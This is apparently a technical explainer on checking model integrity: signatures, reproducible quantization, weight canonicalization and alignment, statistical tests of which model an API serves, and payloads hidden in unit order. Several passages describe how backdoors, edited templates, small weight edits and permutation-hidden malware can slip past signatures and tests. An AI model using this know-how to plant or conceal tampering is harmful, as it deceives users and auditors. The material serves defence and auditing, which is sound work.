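The hash function SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half of the bits in the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. However, an attacker who can replace a model on a website can often replace the hash published beside it. A digital signature prevents this because the publisher creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

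*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry standard for signing models. The publisher lists every file in the release with its hash and signs the whole list, so one signature can cover the weights, configuration and tokenizer. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. NVIDIA's software compares checksums automatically after a download, but its *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate step for users.

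Signatures are less useful if nobody checks them or if they cover only some of the files. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking is still a manual step when operators download models to serve. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that publishers often sign the weights but not the templates, the text that software wraps around each user's message. An attacker can then change how the model behaves without modifying the weights. Signing the whole release and checking the signature whenever the model runs would prevent this.

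A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the model is safe, because a publisher could add a backdoor before signing.

Many users also run a version quantized by someone other than the developer, so the developer's signature does not cover their file. They could in principle repeat the quantization and compare hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories for GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None recorded everything needed to recreate its file exactly. The format has no place to record the compiler and hardware settings, which affect the result. For example, some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. This small difference can change the scale factors used in quantization, and therefore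 the stored numbers.

Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the popular Q4_K_M format. When they added the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the list of formats used for individual matrices, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on x86 processors and five on Arm. One compiler setting gave identical results on every platform they tested and raised perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by only 0.06%. Better records and a common setting could therefore solve much of the problem.

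Liu and Tsai recommend requiring an exact match between files because accepting small differences would be less secure. In their tests, ordinary rounding differences could hide random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, and a targeted edit to the embeddings also escaped detection.

### Canonical forms and their instability

The small ReLU network from earlier sections has units with incoming weights (1, 2) and (3, −1) and outgoing weights 2 and 5. To put it into canonical form, we divide each unit's incoming weights by their length and multiply its outgoing weight by the same number. We then sort the units by outgoing weight.

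| Version | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.45, 0.89), outgoing 4.47 | (0.95, −0.32), outgoing 15.81 |
| Swapped and rescaled | (0.45, 0.89), outgoing 4.47 | (0.95, −0.32), outgoing 15.81 |
| Original, outgoing 5 changed to 5.1 | (0.45, 0.89), outgoing 4.47 | (0.95, −0.32), outgoing 16.13 |

The equivalent copy now looks identical to the original, and the altered network does not.

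Sorting requires a definite order, so *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026), which sorts units by their biases (constants added to their inputs), has to exclude some weight settings. Ties are common because models store weights with limited precision. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has only 128 values from each power of two up to the next, so in a layer of 11,008 units, many would tie if sorted by any single weight.

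Sorting can also exaggerate a small change when two units have nearly equal sort values. Suppose two units have weights (0.500, 3) and (0.501, −2), and we sort by the first number. If fine-tuning lowers 0.501 to 0.499, the units change places. The weight changed by only 0.002, but comparing the sorted lists position by position gives a distance of about 7.1. Rounding after a rescaling can also swap the units. Even if the order stays the same, rounding can change the last digits of the canonical form, so its hash no longer matches.

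A better sorting rule cannot remove this problem entirely. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves that when each unit has two or more weights, every canonical ordering jumps somewhere, even if no two units are identical. Two units with two weights each can be treated as points in a plane. If they turn slowly through half a circle around their midpoint, they swap places, so the unordered pair is the same as at the start and must have the same canonical form. But a rule that never jumped would keep the same unit first throughout, which would reverse the order of the two points, so any rule must jump somewhere during the turn.

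Sorting single numbers avoids the problem because two numbers must become equal before they can swap order. Dym and colleagues also prove that no continuous canonical form exists for rotations and reflections when there are more vectors than coordinates. An embedding table normally has many more token vectors than coordinates, so the result applies to rotations of the residual stream.

These jumps may be rare during light fine-tuning. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) sorted units by their largest weights at each step of training. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the order changed only occasionally and hardly at all in the last phase. In a larger image network, it changed often while the learning rate was high.

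An examiner who has a trusted original can align the suspect model with it instead of sorting units. Alignment uses all of a unit's weights, so a near-tie in one weight matters much less. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) also uses alignment instead of sorting for ReLU networks. Its method removes differences in scale exactly but differences in unit order only approximately.

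### Measuring fine-tuning after alignment

If the only change was a reordering, correct alignment makes the two sets of weights identical. After fine-tuning, a difference remains:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_original.

Its size is the distance between the two sets of weights, which the examiner can divide by the size of W_original. In Guo and colleagues' study of merging defences, this ratio was typically only 0.1–1%, so even a small alignment error can hide the difference. Suppose an examiner mistakenly swaps two unrelated units in a layer of 11,008. If all units have similar lengths, the error alone produces a difference of

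√(4/11,008) ≈ 1.9%.

An examiner can recognise this error because two rows appear to have changed completely while the others have barely moved.

Rounding can also resemble light fine-tuning. If someone rotates a model and stores it in bfloat16, errors of about 0.15% of the weights' size remain after the examiner undoes the rotation. The rank of the difference, meaning its number of independent directions, can help distinguish the two. A ΔW with rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) has rank 1, because the second row is twice the first. Merging a rank-16 LoRA adapter into a matrix produces a difference of rank 16 at most, whereas rounding errors spread over all the available directions. If the file contains both a merged adapter and rounding errors, 16 singular values may stand out above many small ones. Full fine-tuning can also produce a high-rank difference, so high rank does not rule it out.

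The location of the difference can show which parts of the model someone trained. Differences in only the query and value matrices would suggest an adapter on those matrices, and differences in a few rows of the embedding table would suggest that someone changed particular tokens. But size, rank and location do not show what the change does, since a small edit can add a backdoor and a much larger one may only improve the model's Korean.

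The weight difference ΔW does not show which model came first, because swapping the two models reverses its sign but leaves its size, rank and location the same. A third model can help. If two developers separately fine-tune the same base and their changes are unrelated, the squared distance between the fine-tunes is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the base. For example, fine-tunes at distances of 3 and 4 from the base would be about 5 apart. Each fine-tune is then closer to the base than to the other fine-tune, which identifies the base, assuming it is among the three models and neither fine-tune derives from the other.

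Examiners can more easily tell which model came first when a change discards information. Quantization, for example, rounds a full-precision model's weights, and nobody can recover the exact originals from the rounded ones. For ordinary fine-tuning, examiners often need outside evidence such as release dates. Zhang and colleagues cite an "atlas" of public models by Horwitz and colleagues that combines distances between weights with information about each model.

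### Testing which model an API serves

Users of an API, a service that runs a model and returns its replies, usually cannot inspect a file. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare replies from an API with replies from a reference copy of the model. Their test measures how often two replies to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. Let S_ref be the average similarity between two reference replies, S_API the average between two API replies, and S_cross the average between one of each. The distance is

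S_ref + S_API − 2S_cross.

Suppose the reference model answers a one-word question "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the API's model answers "yes" 60% and "no" 40%. Two reference answers agree 68% of the time, two API answers agree 52%, and a reference answer and an API answer agree 56%. The distance between the models is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be 0 if both models answered "yes" at the same rate. The auditor flags the API if the measured distance is larger than chance would normally produce.

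The test can miss differences that appear only in combinations of words. One model might answer "yes yes" or "no no" equally often, while another answers "yes no" or "no yes" equally often. Each word is equally common in each position for both models, so the distance is zero.

The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt. It was much weaker at distinguishing weights stored in 16 bits from the same weights in 32 bits. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after 42 training steps. This held even when Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia passages, so training for one task can have detectable effects on another.

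In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (individual models offered through an API) that served Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Quantization or different settings could also explain the differences, so they do not show that the providers had swapped the models.

Such tests are hard to interpret because honest providers can produce different outputs from the same model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances between copies of the same model even at a reputable provider, because of differences in the software that ran them. For smaller models, the test usually detected quantization only about 5% of the time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs only one API reply per prompt. The test ranks that reply among many that the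 auditor generates with the reference model. If the models match, every rank should be equally likely. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts both tests with checks that compare replies token by token, which require the provider and auditor to share a random seed.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the case in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. For each reply, it calculates how surprising the text is to the advertised model:

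z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation.

The surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to it. Providers often use different values for temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, and this changes the score z of every reply. API-TAIL therefore chooses the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. It flags the API if that count is higher than normal for untampered copies run with various settings.

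When 10% of 200 requests went to another model, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged each of the 26 ordinary endpoints at most 6.9% of the time, although the researchers judged those endpoints honest from public information and a short test of their settings. The two older tests detected no substitutions in the settings the researchers compared, but they had adapted both tests themselves.

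API-TAIL often failed to detect substitution when the substitute was the previous version of the same model. With default request settings, it detected Qwen3.6-27B in place of Qwen3.8-27B 69% of the time when the replies came from one provider, but never when they came from the developer's own platform. Doubling the number of requests to the developer's platform did not help.

Users can also test whether a model has changed since an earlier date, without having a reference copy. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts to which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. If the first token's score is higher than the second's by Δ, the model chooses it with probability

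1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T)),

where T is the temperature. At T = 0.001, a tie gives each token a 50% chance. Raising Δ from 0 to 0.01 increases the first token's chance to more than 99.99%. If Δ were already 1, the same increase would have no visible effect.

The method, B3IT, uses five such prompts and sends each one three times per check. It distinguished models fine-tuned for a single step from unchanged ones with an AUC of 0.87. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them: the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties partly to rounding, so B3IT might also flag a harmless reordering or a change of hardware.

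Some services, called "shadow APIs", advertise well-known models without documenting where they send requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three of these services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, and three more differed substantially from the official models. Google's official API for Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical questions correctly, compared with about 37% for the shadow APIs offering that model. The researchers treat a fingerprint that matches another model as evidence of substitution but not proof, and do not infer that the operator intended to deceive users.

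Query-based tests are weakest against narrow backdoors. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test with 200 random prompts has a 0.02% chance of including it. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that training a backdoor into a model may also change its replies to prompts without the trigger.

### Hidden data in unit order

A file can also be dangerous even if its model behaves exactly as expected, because someone can hide data in the order of the hidden units. Two units have two possible orders, enough to record one bit, and a layer with n units can store up to log₂(n!) bits. For the 11,008 units in each feed-forward layer of Llama 2-7B, Stirling's formula gives

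log₂(11,008!) ≈ [n ln n − n + ½ ln(2πn)] / ln 2 ≈ 131,900 bits,

or about 16 kB. All 32 layers together could hold about 528 kB, enough for some malicious programs. An evaluation of the model's answers would not detect this data. A publisher's signature would reveal that someone had added it later, but not that the publisher had included it before signing.

Wood and Stringer conclude in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (September 2026) that users cannot rely on detecting data hidden in the order of a model's units. Ordinary training leaves the units in an arbitrary order, so an unusual-looking order is not evidence of tampering. They recommend reordering the units at random instead, which destroys the hidden data and preserves the model's function.

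An earlier defence by Gilkarov and Dubin moved only about 60% of a language model's weights. Wood and Stringer move every weight by also reordering the coordinates of the residual stream, which affects every weight matrix, and by choosing only permutations that leave no item in its original place. Excluding other permutations matters most when there are few items to reorder. For example, the small model TinyLlama has four key-value heads per layer, and 7 of their 24 possible orders leave at least two heads where they were.

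In tests on TinyLlama, the new defence made the hidden data unrecoverable every time for each of three earlier hiding methods. The older defence never succeeded when the data was in the embedding table, and succeeded 77% to 98% of the time when the data was in an attention matrix.

Wood and Stringer measured the effect of rounding by running the original and reordered models on 500 Wikipedia sentences and checking how often both gave the same most likely next token. For two of the models, they made the same comparison with a mild 8-bit quantization.

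| Model | Agreement after reordering | Agreement after 8-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 98.75% | 97.60% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.67% | 98.43% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.06% | – |

Running TinyLlama with 32-bit numbers raised agreement to 100%. Measured by the overall change in token probabilities, reordering affected Mistral slightly more than the quantization did. The sentences were at most 100 tokens long, so the results do not show how much texts would diverge at greater lengths.

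Users should check the publisher's signature before reordering a model, because the reordered file won't match it. Reordering can also erase a watermark that identifies the customer. It does not remove a backdoor, because the reordered model still computes the same function.
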